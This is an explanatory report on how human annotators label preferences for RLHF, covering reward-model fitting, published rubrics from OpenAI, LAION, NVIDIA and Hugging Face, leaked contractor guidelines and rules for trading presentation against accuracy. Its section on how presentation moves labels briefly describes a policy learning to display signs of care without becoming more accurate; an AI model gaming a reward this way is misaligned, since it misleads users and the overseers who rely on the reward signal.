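# How annotators weigh presentation against helpfulness when labelling preferences for RLHF

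## From a comparison of two answers to a training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgements of their answers. Developers start with a language model trained to continue text from very large collections of writing. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) calls the model at this stage a "document generator", with the biases of its documents built in. RLHF, one of the main methods for turning this model into an assistant, has three steps. First, people compare pairs of answers. The developer then trains a second model to predict their choices. Finally, the assistant learns, by trial and error, to write answers that the second model scores highly.

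Developers pay or recruit annotators to compare the answers, and each judgement an annotator records is called a preference label. The second model is called the reward model. The assistant in training is called the policy, the usual term in reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions.

Annotators judge whole answers, which have both content and presentation. Content is what the answer says and does, including whether it is correct, complete and follows the request. Presentation is how the answer is put, including its structure and formatting, tone, repetition, wordiness, grammar and spelling. The two can overlap. If a user asks for a table and gets a paragraph, the layout is wrong, but the fault is mainly one of content because the answer doesn't follow the request. Helpfulness is how useful the answer is overall to the person who asked. Developers disagree on whether it includes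 presentation.

### One labelling task

Companies rarely publish the instructions they give annotators, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, but the chipmaker NVIDIA released its full guidelines along with about 40,000 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The prompts came from real users' conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, two models from a pool of 17 each wrote an answer, and three to five annotators judged the pair independently. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and experience as software engineers to judge code.

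One example in the guidelines is the prompt "Who won the Euro 2024". The first answer names Spain and places the final on 13 July in Munich. The second names England, on 14 July in Berlin. (Spain won, on 14 July, in Berlin.)

An annotator who receives such a pair first decides whether to skip it, for instance because the prompt contains private data or asks for medical advice. The annotator may look up facts with a search engine but may not use an AI tool. The annotator then scores each answer from 1 to 5 on five scales: correctness and completeness, coherence and clarity, complexity of language, wordiness, and overall helpfulness. Each helpfulness score needs an explanation of 50 to 250 words.

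The annotator then chooses between the answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and gives a reason of 10 to 50 words. The scale has no zero, so the annotator cannot declare a tie, but can select a separate option if both answers are so bad that choosing between them would be pointless.

Annotators should prefer the Spain answer here. It contains two mistakes and the England answer only one, but the guidelines tell annotators to weigh the impact of mistakes rather than count them, and the user wanted to know who won, which the Spain answer gets right. The two answers also look alike, which makes the choice easy. If the England answer had a heading, the result in bold and a friendly closing line, presentation would favour it even though its content is worse. Real pairs will usually differ in both presentation and content because two different models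 write the answers.

To turn several judgements of a pair into one label, Wang and colleagues kept the three that agreed most closely, and discarded the pair if even those three lay more than two points apart. They averaged the three and rounded to a whole number, so choices of −2, −2 and −1 give a label of −2. Pairs that averaged out at zero stayed in the published dataset, but the researchers left them out when they trained the reward model.

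Other developers collect labels differently. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes five-point scales that allow a tie, an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that does not, and plain thumbs-up buttons. Most of the training data consists of comparisons, because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and many requests, such as one for a short poem about a goldfish, have no correct answer to check against. A preference label is therefore only relative. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer need not be right, since it was only better than the alternative on the screen and both may have been wrong.

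### Fitting the reward model

A policy writes far too many answers during training for annotators to judge them all, so a reward model scores them instead. Given a prompt and an answer, it outputs a single number, the reward. Wang and colleagues built theirs from Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by adding a layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the answer into that number.

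The labels contain no such numbers, only choices. To get from one to the other, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

A and B are two answers to the same prompt, r(A) and r(B) are their rewards, and P = σ(r(A) − r(B)) is the probability that an annotator prefers A. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Because P depends only on the gap, adding ten points to both rewards changes nothing, and a reward of 4 means little until it is compared with the reward of another answer to the same prompt.

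For each labelled pair, the developer uses the formula to compute how probable the reward model makes the annotator's actual choice, then adjusts the model to make that choice more probable. Training minimises the loss −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer's reward is 1 higher than the rejected answer's, and 1.31 when it is 1 lower. In the second case, the push to raise the chosen answer's reward relative to the other's is about 2.7 times as strong. In this basic form, a choice of "slightly better" counts for as much as "much better". Wang and colleagues used a scaled version in which stronger preferences weigh more, but Lambert notes that developers have often reduced even finely graded scales to a win or loss.

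That one number combines everything that influenced the annotator's choice. It reflects tone, format and length along with helpfulness and honesty, as Lambert observes, and also the annotator's culture and the interface used for the comparison. The standard reward model learns only from the text of the two answers and which one the annotator preferred. It doesn't use the five separate ratings or the written reasons, though developers may keep these on file.

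In an invented example, being correct adds 1.0 to an answer's reward and a clean layout adds 0.6. A correct but plain answer then scores 0.4 more than a wrong but well laid out one, and the formula predicts that annotators will choose it 60% of the time, compared with 73% if layout had no effect. If layout were worth 1.2, they would choose the wrong answer more often than not. Fitting a reward model therefore involves estimating how much presentation counts relative to content, even if nobody intended to trade one against the other.

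The rate comes from the annotators' behaviour and may not match their instructions. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) makes a related point about AI agents that have to repair damage they have caused. Human annotators and a language model can weigh the same written criteria differently, and a reward model learns the humans' weighting from their choices without anyone stating it.

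A single score also hides disagreement. A gap of 1 could mean that everyone in a group leans mildly towards bullet points, or that 73% always choose them and 27% never do. Scores also put answers in a fixed order, so if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. Lambert doubts that people are so consistent. Their preferences shift during labelling and depend on how the choice is framed. For complicated answers, they can even prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

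### Training the policy

The third step involves no annotators. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the training algorithm makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Wang and colleagues had the policy write four answers per prompt and compared each score with the average of the other three. If the scores were 3, 1, 1 and 1, the difference would be +2 for the first answer, making it more likely, and about −0.67 for each of the others, making them less likely.

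Left alone, this process can carry the policy a long way from ordinary writing, into text unlike anything the annotators judged. Developers usually add a brake, so that the policy maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. The constant β sets how strongly that movement is penalized, and Wang and colleagues set it at 0.01. The penalty applies to movement in general, not specifically to changes in presentation. So if a bold heading earns slightly more reward on most prompts, the policy can gain that extra reward repeatedly, and training may amplify a preference that was weak in the labels.

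Some developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference labels without a separate reward model. The labels are no less important in this case, because whatever influenced the annotators' choices still directly affects the policy.

### Three ways presentation can move a label

Sometimes presentation makes an answer more useful. Someone replacing a bicycle's inner tube can find their place in a numbered list more easily than in a dense paragraph. An annotator who prefers the list has judged correctly, and a policy that learns to number such steps has improved.

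Annotators may also use presentation to judge quality they can't easily check. An annotator with a few minutes and a question about medieval land records may be unable to tell which of two answers is right. If one has clear sections, exact terms and no spelling mistakes, the annotator may assume that its writer was careful. That is a fair guess about human writers, but a less reliable one about language models, which can write fluent, well-organised prose about things they have got wrong. The guess also becomes less reliable during training, because a policy rewarded for signs of care can learn to produce them without making its answers more accurate.

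Or an annotator may simply enjoy the presentation, such as a warm opening, a compliment or a lively tone, without thinking the answer is any more accurate. These features may not make the answer any more helpful to the person who asked.

These cases look identical in the data because each is recorded only as a win for the better-presented answer, and a single choice may involve all of them. Telling them apart takes an experiment. If annotators stop favouring the tidy answer once they can see which one is correct, they were using tidiness as a clue to correctness. If they still favour it, the researcher needs to find out whether people actually get more done with the tidy version. The preference is justified if they do. Otherwise it is style bias, meaning a preference for some feature of presentation beyond what it adds to the answer's usefulness. Relying on a misleading clue also produces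 style bias, but better ways of checking facts would help with that kind and do little about a bias that comes from taste.

Lambert considers wordiness and formatting relatively easy to detect and to counteract in training. Flattery is harder, because it reflects human weaknesses that writers of labelling instructions may not think to mention.

### Human labels in 2026

The leading companies still use human preference labels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September, lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the crowd workers who help to improve its models. However, Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI judgements used to train the latest models is unknown.

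Besides human labels, rewards now also come from automatic checks and model graders. An automatic check is a program that tests whether the answer to a maths problem is right or whether a piece of code runs correctly. A model grader is a language model that judges answers in place of a person. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, describes how the developers combined sources of reward, training the model on automatically checkable tasks, then with RLHF, then on checkable tasks again. Some of the checks concerned only form. In one set of tasks, the model earned its reward if its output matched a required data format exactly, regardless of what the output said.

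For the RLHF stage, the Nemotron developers used a model grader that reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring them. Human judgement still enters indirectly, because the developers trained the grader to reproduce recorded scores and rankings from the HelpSteer3 labels and from votes on Arena, a public website where visitors choose between two models' answers. They also added some machine-made safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) likewise mixed about 50,000 human-labelled pairs with machine-made ones, for a total of 82,000. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, collected no new labels and used an existing reward model.

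Another alternative is to score an answer against a list of requirements. In one of the training runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), the reward for using software tools was the share of required criteria the model met, with deductions for doing things it should not. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), written criteria and preferences are now the two dominant kinds of supervision where no automatic check exists. Early reports favour criteria for some tasks, such as following detailed instructions. The two kinds of supervision have rarely been compared directly in expert fields, because few datasets contain both kinds of judgement from the same experts on the same tasks.

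This probably makes presentation a larger part of what human labels are used to judge. Programs can do much of the checking in maths and code, but they cannot tell whether a story is engaging (Wang and colleagues' example) or which of two explanations is clearer, and wording and arrangement matter a lot for such requests. Labels are also reused to train later models, so a liking for a certain layout can pass into assistants that the annotators never saw. The HelpSteer3 annotators compared answers from models that were popular in August 2024, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) was still using their choices in March 2026.

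## How published rubrics define structure, tone, repetition and grammar

Annotators learn what counts as good presentation from their guidelines, which contain the rating criteria and scales (the rubric), examples, and rules for trade-offs. Of the few organisations that have published guidelines, some make presentation part of helpfulness, some give it its own scale, and one left it almost entirely to the annotator's taste.

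### The documents

OpenAI published part of the instructions it gave annotators for InstructGPT, a 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT. Annotators judged whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and most of the guidance on presentation came under "helpful". Of the six examples of helpful behaviour, one was writing in clear language and another was avoiding rambling answers and repetition of the question. The other four concerned understanding the request, for instance by asking for clarification when it was too confusing. None mentioned formatting or spelling. OpenAI used these instructions for its final evaluation of the models. It had revised them during the project, so annotators labelled at least some of the training data under earlier versions.

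LAION's *Guidelines* are much more detailed. LAION, a German non-profit that releases open datasets, wrote them for OpenAssistant, a 2023 project in which volunteers both wrote and judged the assistant's answers. The guidelines therefore list separate rules for writing and ranking. Annotators also rated each answer's quality, which LAION defined as how well the answer followed the guidelines. Accuracy and helpfulness mattered most, but typos and missing paragraph breaks could also lower the rating.

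*Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) gave annotators far less guidance. Lambert, working at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, adapted some of OpenAI's InstructGPT instructions but left out the points about clear language and rambling. Annotators compared two answers on a scale from 1 to 8, favouring whichever they personally found more useful. The only instruction about presentation was that answers should be complete, with no words cut off. Two annotators could therefore follow the instructions and still disagree about whether bullet points made an answer better.

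NVIDIA's annotators rated presentation on separate scales. The five scales that Wang and colleagues used for HelpSteer3 in 2025 come from the first HelpSteer dataset, from 2023, in which annotators judged repetition and consistency of style as part of coherence.

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave, but it may not be a guide for annotators. OpenAI intended to give the first draft, *Model Spec* (2024), to researchers and annotators as guidelines for producing RLHF data. It had not yet used the draft in that form, though it had based parts of it on documents already in use for RLHF. By October 2025, the overview and style rules no longer mentioned annotators (OpenAI, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), its main readers are people, including employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers, rather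 than models. Employees who write annotator guidelines may well draw on it, but OpenAI doesn't say so.

The Model Spec is still worth comparing with the others because OpenAI trains its models towards it and because it covers tone in far more detail. The October 2025 style rules are probably close to the current ones. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update to the Spec, but the listed changes are mostly about other subjects, such as conversations with teenagers and questions based on false premises.

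| Document | Structure and formatting | Tone | Repetition and length | Grammar and spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's InstructGPT instructions, 2022 | Clear language; no example about layout | Kindness and respect, under "harmless" | No rambling; no repeating the question | No example |
| LAION, for OpenAssistant, 2023 | Paragraphs, line breaks and Markdown | Polite, friendly and consistent | Concise, with relevant detail | No typos or grammatical errors |
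| Lambert, for Hugging Face, 2023 | Complete answers, no cut-off words | Left to the annotator | Left to the annotator | Left to the annotator |
| Wang and colleagues, for HelpSteer3, 2025 | Readable layout, under coherence | Only unwarranted changes of style | Repetition under coherence; a neutral scale for length | Awkward phrasing and run-on sentences, under coherence |
| OpenAI, Model Spec, October 2025 | Markdown by default, with restraint | Professional and warm; refusals never preachy | Thorough, without redundant text | Correct by default |

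### Structure and formatting

LAION asked volunteers to split longer answers into paragraphs and to use Markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold text, lists, tables and blocks of code. When ranking answers, volunteers had to penalize any that were hard to read because they lacked formatting or capital letters. LAION had no rule against too much formatting.

Wang and colleagues instructed HelpSteer3 annotators to generally prefer answers that were more readable because of their "appropriate" use of paragraphs, lists and tables. They didn't define "appropriate", so annotators had to decide for themselves whether, say, a three-sentence answer needed a heading. If an answer didn't use a format the user had requested, annotators counted that under correctness and completeness instead. Annotators who judged code also checked whether it followed an established coding style and had enough comments,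 which don't affect how a program runs but can matter a great deal to the next programmer who has to change it.

In 2023 LAION worried about too little formatting, but OpenAI has since moved towards using less of it. In the 2024 draft of OpenAI's Model Spec, an assistant talking to a person would by default use Markdown and a "chatty" style, and would keep formatting to a minimum when another program was going to read its output. The October 2025 edition keeps Markdown as the default but adds that the assistant should use bold, italics and bullet points judiciously, to help the reader scan the answer. In May 2026, OpenAI's release notes listed fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers among the improvements in an update to one of its ChatGPT models.

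Structure also includes the order in which an answer presents its material. In one Model Spec example, a user asks for the capital of France. The good answer is a single sentence naming Paris. The bad one opens with France's location, history and cuisine and reaches Paris only in its last sentence, so the user has to search for the answer even though the response contains no errors. For a question that needs an estimate, such as the number of piano tuners in Chicago, the best answer gives the figure first and then the assumptions behind it. OpenAI counts putting the reasoning first as a minor fault and omitting the explanation as a violation.

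The October 2025 edition made an exception for models that could not reason privately before answering. Their answers to hard problems could look like an "inner monologue", including dead ends, because avoiding errors mattered more than tidiness. The August 2026 update removed outdated guidance for such models, probably including this passage.

The right structure also depends on the medium. In a spoken conversation about planning a birthday party, OpenAI treats an answer that goes through seven headings, from venue to memories, as a violation, and prefers a short overview followed by an offer of more detail. The same list might be acceptable on a screen, so an annotator who reads a transcript of a spoken answer could easily misjudge it.

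### The coherence scale in HelpSteer3

Most of the presentation faults in HelpSteer3 fall under one scale, coherence and clarity. Its levels run from 5 down to 1:

- **5:** The answer is clear and consistent throughout, and the reader can follow it without effort.
- **4:** One or two places are confusing, or there is a small amount of repetition or irrelevant material.
- **3:** The answer is a little unclear. It may contain run-on sentences, contradictions, blatant repetition or a lot of irrelevant material.
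- **2:** Most of the answer is hard to follow, with constant repetition or mostly irrelevant content, but some parts are still clear.
- **1:** The answer is incomprehensible or completely irrelevant. It may also be in the wrong language, such as Spanish when the user wrote in Portuguese.

For example, a recipe that gives the oven temperature twice would probably get a 4, and one that restates several steps in full might get a 3. Annotators have to judge where "a small amount" of repetition becomes "blatant". They also compare the answer with the earlier conversation, so it can lose points for repeating something the assistant said two messages before or for switching style without a reason.

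Alongside the score, annotators tick boxes for specific faults. There are seven:

- irrelevant information
- repetitions
- contradictions
- awkward phrasing or a formatting issue
- style changes
- failure to address a false premise, mistake or ambiguity in the prompt
- an answer in a different language from the prompt, unless the user asked for one

Only the last box comes with suggested deductions, which are two points for an English answer to a Chinese prompt and four for a Japanese one. The deduction for English is smaller because Wang and colleagues assumed that users can read it. Annotators decide how much to deduct for the other faults.

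The scale covers both content and presentation, so a contradiction about a date and a string of run-on sentences can each bring an answer down to a 3. The tick boxes help to separate these faults, but one box covers both awkward phrasing and formatting. A tick there could mean a clumsy sentence or a broken table. Anyone using these ratings to work out how much annotators care about layout would also need to read their written reasons.

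### Length and complexity

On the coherence scale, a 5 is better than a 1, but a higher score for verbosity or complexity means only that the answer is more verbose or complex, not that it is better or worse.

A verbosity rating of 1 means the answer is as short as it can be, and a 5 means it is particularly long, wordy or detailed for what the user asked. If the prompt is a yes-or-no question, an answer of "yes" is succinct, and one that says "yes", restates the question as a sentence and then explains its reasoning is verbose. Two answers of the same length can get different ratings if their prompts called for different amounts of detail. Annotators rate the answer as a whole, so a very long list usually counts as verbose even if every item is brief.

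The complexity scale rates how much education or expertise a reader needs to understand an answer. A child under six could understand an answer rated 1, and someone who has finished high school could probably follow a 3. A 4 suits someone studying the subject at university, and a 5 requires deep expertise, typically at postgraduate level.

Wang and colleagues kept these scales neutral because good answers can be long or short. A verbose answer may be repetitive or full of useful detail, and a succinct one may be wrong. They had annotators penalize padding under coherence and missing information under correctness. An answer too technical for an ordinary adult also loses points for coherence if a simpler one was possible. Keeping length separate from quality also lets researchers check whether annotators favour long answers even when these are no more correct or clear.

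The separation is only partial. The overall helpfulness rating takes all the other scales into account, and an answer must contain no unnecessary information to get the top score. Wang and colleagues also wrote a shorter set of criteria for a language model they trained to judge answers. It asks whether the answer gives enough detail "without being too verbose", so length again counts as part of quality.

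The other organisations expect answers to be an appropriate length, but they don't tell annotators how to measure it. LAION asked for concise answers that still included relevant further details. It told annotators not to rank answers by length itself, but to penalise those in which superfluous details made up a large part of the text and obscured what the user wanted.

OpenAI's Model Spec gives reasons for both long and short answers. Longer answers can teach the user more, and a complete email or program is more useful than a fragment that the user has to finish. But redundant text wastes the reader's time and the developer's money, since developers generally pay by the token (a word or part of a word). OpenAI wants longer answers for complicated or sensitive subjects, such as how a small claims court works, and shorter ones for simple factual questions and casual conversation.

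Its rule on repetition is broader than InstructGPT's, which covered only information from the question. The assistant should also avoid repeating what it has already told the user. In one example, a user who has already received instructions for installing some software asks for sample code. An answer that begins by repeating the installation steps violates the rule, even if everything in it is correct. An annotator who saw only the last question and answer could not notice the repetition.

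### Tone

LAION asked for a friendly, approachable tone and for politeness even when the user was rude. Its annotators rated answers on one scale from rude to polite and another from serious to humorous. HelpSteer3 has no scale for tone. An answer that is effusive throughout could get a 5 for coherence because its style is consistent. Annotators could still lower its helpfulness score, which covers any quality the other scales miss, but they had no definition of good tone.

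In July 2025 Business Insider reported on training documents it had obtained from projects for Google and Meta, in which contractors had to look for "preachy" answers. Freelancers working through Alignerr and through Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, were told to find and remove any hint of lecturing or nudging, including in conversations about sensitive and controversial subjects. In a Google project on Outlier codenamed Mint, contractors received lists of sample answers to avoid. They sometimes also rewrote the answers themselves.

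According to Business Insider, the companies hoped friendlier chatbots would increase engagement and that users would no longer feel lectured. But someone who asks a medical question may be better served by an unwelcome warning than by an answer that makes them want to keep chatting. If annotators penalize the warning because it sounds preachy, the assistant may learn to leave out its useful content along with the preachy tone.

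OpenAI's Model Spec also has a rule that refusals should never be preachy. One example gives two refusals to a user who asks for racist jokes. In the acceptable one, the assistant says that it doesn't write material insulting people for their race, then offers other jokes. In the unacceptable one, it says that it can't "in good conscience" condone racism, tells the user to treat everyone with kindness and suggests celebrating diversity. Only the unacceptable answer comments on the user's morals. The acceptable answer is also more useful because it provides something funny, so an annotator who preferred it might be responding to content as well as tone.

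In another example, a teenager complains about being grounded for coming home 15 minutes late. OpenAI rejects an answer explaining that parents sometimes impose consequences, as close to a lecture. It also rejects a chummy answer that suggests sneaking out of the window next time. The acceptable answer agrees that the punishment feels harsh and asks what might make the extra time indoors more bearable. These distinctions are hard to convey to annotators in a rule against preachiness, which may be why Google's contractors received sample answers.

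Guidelines can differ widely on warnings. LAION told annotators to penalize answers without adequate warnings. It also wanted the assistant to remind users, on risky subjects such as medicine and law, that it is a language model and could be wrong. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages excessive disclaimers, including reminders that the assistant is an AI, because users may find them condescending. The same reminder could therefore raise an answer's rank under LAION's rules and lower it under OpenAI's. A developer who combined labels made under both sets of rules would train the reward model on contradictory judgements.

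By default, OpenAI wants its assistant to sound like a colleague rather than a close friend. Its answers should be polite enough for the user to show to a coworker, teacher or doctor, and warm, sometimes playful, without being sugary or sounding like therapy. Even a correct answer can be rejected for its tone. In one example, a user asks how two apps can agree on a secret key, and all three sample answers name the same method. OpenAI accepts the one that shows some appreciation of how clever the method is. It rejects another as too dry, though it concedes that the answer is good, and rejects the third for romantic phrasing about a "mathematical dance".

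Most of these rules are defaults that the user can change, sometimes unintentionally. A user who types "Hello" should get a courteous greeting, but one who types "yooooooooo" should get "Yo!", and OpenAI marks the courteous greeting as too formal a reply to the second user. Annotators who apply such a rule have to judge the user's tone first to decide whether the assistant's tone is appropriate.

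OpenAI has also adjusted the tone of its models several times in 2026. According to its release notes, it made the default personality of one ChatGPT model more conversational in January, then made the model's answers more "measured and grounded" in February. In March it cut unnecessary caveats from the next model, along with teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…". Preference labels collected under one idea of good tone may soon be out of date, though not every change requires new labels. The January change was made to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts.

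### Grammar and spelling

LAION was the strictest about grammar. It told volunteers not to leave typos or grammatical errors in an answer unless the user had asked for them, and to penalize errors that made an answer hard to read. OpenAI also asks for correct spelling, grammar and punctuation in its Model Spec.

HelpSteer3 has no scale or box for grammar alone. Run-on sentences appear at level 3 of the coherence scale, awkward phrasing shares a box with another problem, and small mistakes hardly count when annotators choose between two answers. Wang and colleagues were stricter about the annotators' own writing, requiring them to give their reasons in complete sentences with no grammatical or spelling errors.

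Rubrics probably give grammar little space because language models now write well, and a rule about mistakes can't separate two answers that contain none. OpenAssistant's answers came from volunteers, who make typos, so LAION had more reason to mention typos. Language models are more likely to make errors that a grammar rule would miss, such as answering in a language the user didn't choose.

### Secret guidelines and unfollowed rules

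The public often learns about unpublished guidelines through leaks. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale AI managed client projects in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Business Insider reviewed 85 of these documents, totalling thousands of pages. They included standards for expressiveness in Meta's speech training and at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google projects. Futurism reported that the magazine Inc. had uncovered safety guidelines from Surge AI, another company that supplies annotators, on subjects such as medical advice and hate speech.

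These documents are unlikely to be typical, because journalists have much more reason to report on hate speech and preachy chatbots than on a rule about bullet points. The published guidelines aren't representative either, because they come mainly from organisations that wanted to release open data. The largest companies could have much more detailed instructions about layout and wordiness than anything in public, or almost none.

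It is also hard to know what a company does with the ratings. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) quotes Google's statement to The Guardian that the ratings people give its AI products help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". The statement doesn't rule out indirect effects, for instance if Google uses the ratings to decide which version of a model to release. It is also hard to apply to the contractors who rewrote preachy answers, because the new versions would make good training examples but would be of little use for measuring preachiness.

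Annotators may be unable to follow a rule even when it is public. Google's instructions for Bard, its earlier chatbot, were leaked. According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, annotators in some cases had to grade answers from what they already knew or a quick web search, and didn't need to check facts rigorously. In one training example, they had to judge Bard's advice on doses of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. Annotators who can't tell whether a dose is right may fall back on tone and layout, even if the rubric puts accuracy first.

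The trained models don't fully follow written rules either. In OpenAI's own tests of compliance with the Model Spec, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80 percent range. Those tests cover the whole document, including safety, so compliance with the style rules alone could be higher or lower. OpenAI's reasons for the gap include that training can lag behind changes to the text or accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it. To measure how closely annotators follow their guidelines, researchers need the guidelines and the resulting labels, and NVIDIA and LAION have released both.

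## Rules annotators are given for weighing presentation against helpfulness

Guidelines deal with cases where the better-presented answer is less accurate in three main ways. Some leave the annotator to weigh the qualities and make an overall judgement. Others specify which quality normally takes priority and set conditions for exceptions. Many rank the criteria, so that a lower one decides only when the answers tie on the higher ones.

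An invented example shows how the rules differ. A user asks, "Do the clocks go forward or back in Britain in October?" A rough answer correctly says that they go back one hour at 2 a.m. on the last Sunday of the month, but it repeats this in a second sentence and misspells three words. A polished answer has no spelling mistakes and puts the date in bold, but it says the clocks go forward. In another version, the polished answer gets only the hour wrong (3 a.m. instead of 2 a.m.), which is trivial for most users because they will be asleep.

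### Overall judgement

Lambert's instructions for Hugging Face have annotators choose the answer they personally find more useful, and contain no rule for trade-offs. The eight-point slider has no midpoint, so an annotator who considers the answers tied has to pick 4 or 5, either of which records a slight preference.

Besides cut-off words, the instructions warn against answers that only promise to do the task and answers that turn into an imaginary conversation between a human and an AI. Neither warning helps an annotator choose between the two answers about changing the clocks. An annotator who notices that the polished answer gets the direction wrong will choose the rough one, since the polished one would leave the user's clocks two hours fast. But Lambert asks for research only when the topic is unfamiliar, and many people who are familiar with clock changes still get the direction wrong.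 If the polished answer gets only the hour wrong, most annotators would probably still choose it. An annotator who cares more about accuracy could choose the rough answer and would be following the instructions just as well.

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 experts compare long research reports written by AI systems on alignment with what the user wanted to know, usefulness, completeness and coherence. The researchers set no fixed weights because they wanted the labels to capture how people trade these qualities off for different questions. When the qualities conflicted, though, the experts prioritised them in the order listed, with coherence last, because a fluent, well-structured report is of limited use if it doesn't answer the question.

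Accuracy is not one of the four qualities. Before the experts saw the reports, human reviewers and a language model removed those with evident factual errors and kept the best two for each question. This makes an expert less likely to prefer a well-presented report that contains false claims, but it also leaves pairs that are closer in content, so presentation is more likely to determine which one the expert prefers. To limit this effect, the guidelines give credit for headings, bold text and bullet points only if they improve coherence or alignment, and they penalize padding. Experts must read both reports in full before comparing them, and Lv and colleagues flagged any pair that an expert finished in under three minutes.

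*Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, has annotators first score each answer against written criteria. They then compare answers with equal scores by overall preference, without detailed criteria, and check the final ranking against the scores. Personal taste can therefore decide between two answers with the same score, but it isn't supposed to rank an answer above one that scored higher.

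### A default with exceptions

OpenAI's instructions for its final evaluation of InstructGPT set a default. For most tasks, annotators had to rate a more truthful and harmless answer above a more helpful one. They could prefer the more helpful answer only if all of these conditions held:

- It was much more helpful.
- It was only slightly less truthful or harmless.
- The task did not seem to be in a high-stakes domain, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

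OpenAI counted clear language and the avoidance of repetition as part of helpfulness, so good presentation could outweigh an error only through this exception. (When annotators labelled the training data, OpenAI had them put helpfulness first.)

If the polished answer gets the direction wrong, it fails the second condition, because it is far from the truth on the one thing the user asked. If it gets only the hour wrong, it meets the second and third conditions but fails the first, because a repeated sentence and three misspelled words don't make the rough answer much less helpful. The rough answer therefore wins in both cases, and would lose only if it were so garbled that the user struggled to find the information.

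The rule leaves room for judgement because OpenAI didn't define "much" or "slightly". For borderline cases, it told annotators to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them. This is close to Lambert's question, so an annotator who found the clock example borderline could still choose the polished answer.

### Priority orders

NVIDIA published a strict priority order in 2024 and a looser one in 2025. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released the earlier guidelines with the data for *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The order was instruction following, correctness, formatting and clarity, and annotators had to favour the higher criterion in any trade-off. Overall helpfulness was not on the list, and annotators rated it separately.

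Both clock answers address the question, so annotators should judge them on correctness and prefer the rough answer, whichever error the polished one contains. Annotators could choose "slightly better" only if the answers did not differ in correctness or instruction following, and had to choose "much better" if one answer was correct and the other wasn't. If the polished answer gave the wrong hour, a literal reading would require the strongest possible preference for the rough one, which is harder to defend than the choice of winner. The rules also ranked formatting above clarity, so a neat but confusing table could beat a clear paragraph.

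For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues merged formatting into clarity and put overall helpfulness at the top:

1. **Overall helpfulness:** This should agree with the preference and determine its strength.
2. **Correctness and completeness:** Annotators consider which answer best follows the instructions and which is least affected by false or misleading statements.
3. **Coherence and clarity:** Annotators generally prefer the answer that is easier to understand.
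4. **Length:** This normally has no direct effect, but may decide between answers that are tied on everything above.
5. **Complexity of language:** This also matters only in a tie, when the annotator may follow personal taste.

Annotators can use small typos and grammatical errors to choose between answers that otherwise look equal, but should otherwise ignore them unless they badly affect readability. Failing to use a requested format counts under correctness, so giving a list when the user asked for a table is a more serious fault than giving an untidy list the user didn't request.

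An example from the 2024 guidelines shows how much a requested format can matter. The user wants a list of ways to increase oxygen emissions, labelled with lower-case letters starting from D. One answer uses capitals and also makes false claims about respiration, but the sample explanation for rating the other answer "much better" mentions the capitals first.

In the clock example, HelpSteer3 annotators ignore the typos but not the repetition. If the polished answer has the direction wrong, the rough one is much better. If only the hour is wrong, both answers might get 4 out of 5 for helpfulness, the rough one because of its repetition and the polished one because of its error. The annotator then compares correctness, which makes the rough answer slightly better. But if the repetition annoys the annotator enough to lower the rough answer's score to 3, the polished answer wins on helpfulness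 and the annotator never compares correctness.

LAION's volunteers put factual accuracy and helpfulness "first and foremost", with neither taking priority. They had to rank an answer that admits to not knowing below correct answers but above incorrect ones. "I don't know" would therefore rank above the polished answer that has the clocks going forward. LAION didn't specify how large an error makes an answer incorrect, so on a literal reading "I don't know" would also rank above the answer that is wrong only about the hour, even though that answer gives users the information they wanted.

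Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines* reverse OpenAI's default by ranking helpfulness above accuracy, and accuracy above harmlessness. The reversal has a limited effect because helpfulness here means following the instructions and helping to solve the task, and a polished answer with the wrong direction does not help. If the polished answer gets only the hour wrong, both answers solve the task and the rough one wins on accuracy. The polished answer gets no credit for its looks in either case, because the definitions of the three criteria don't mention presentation.

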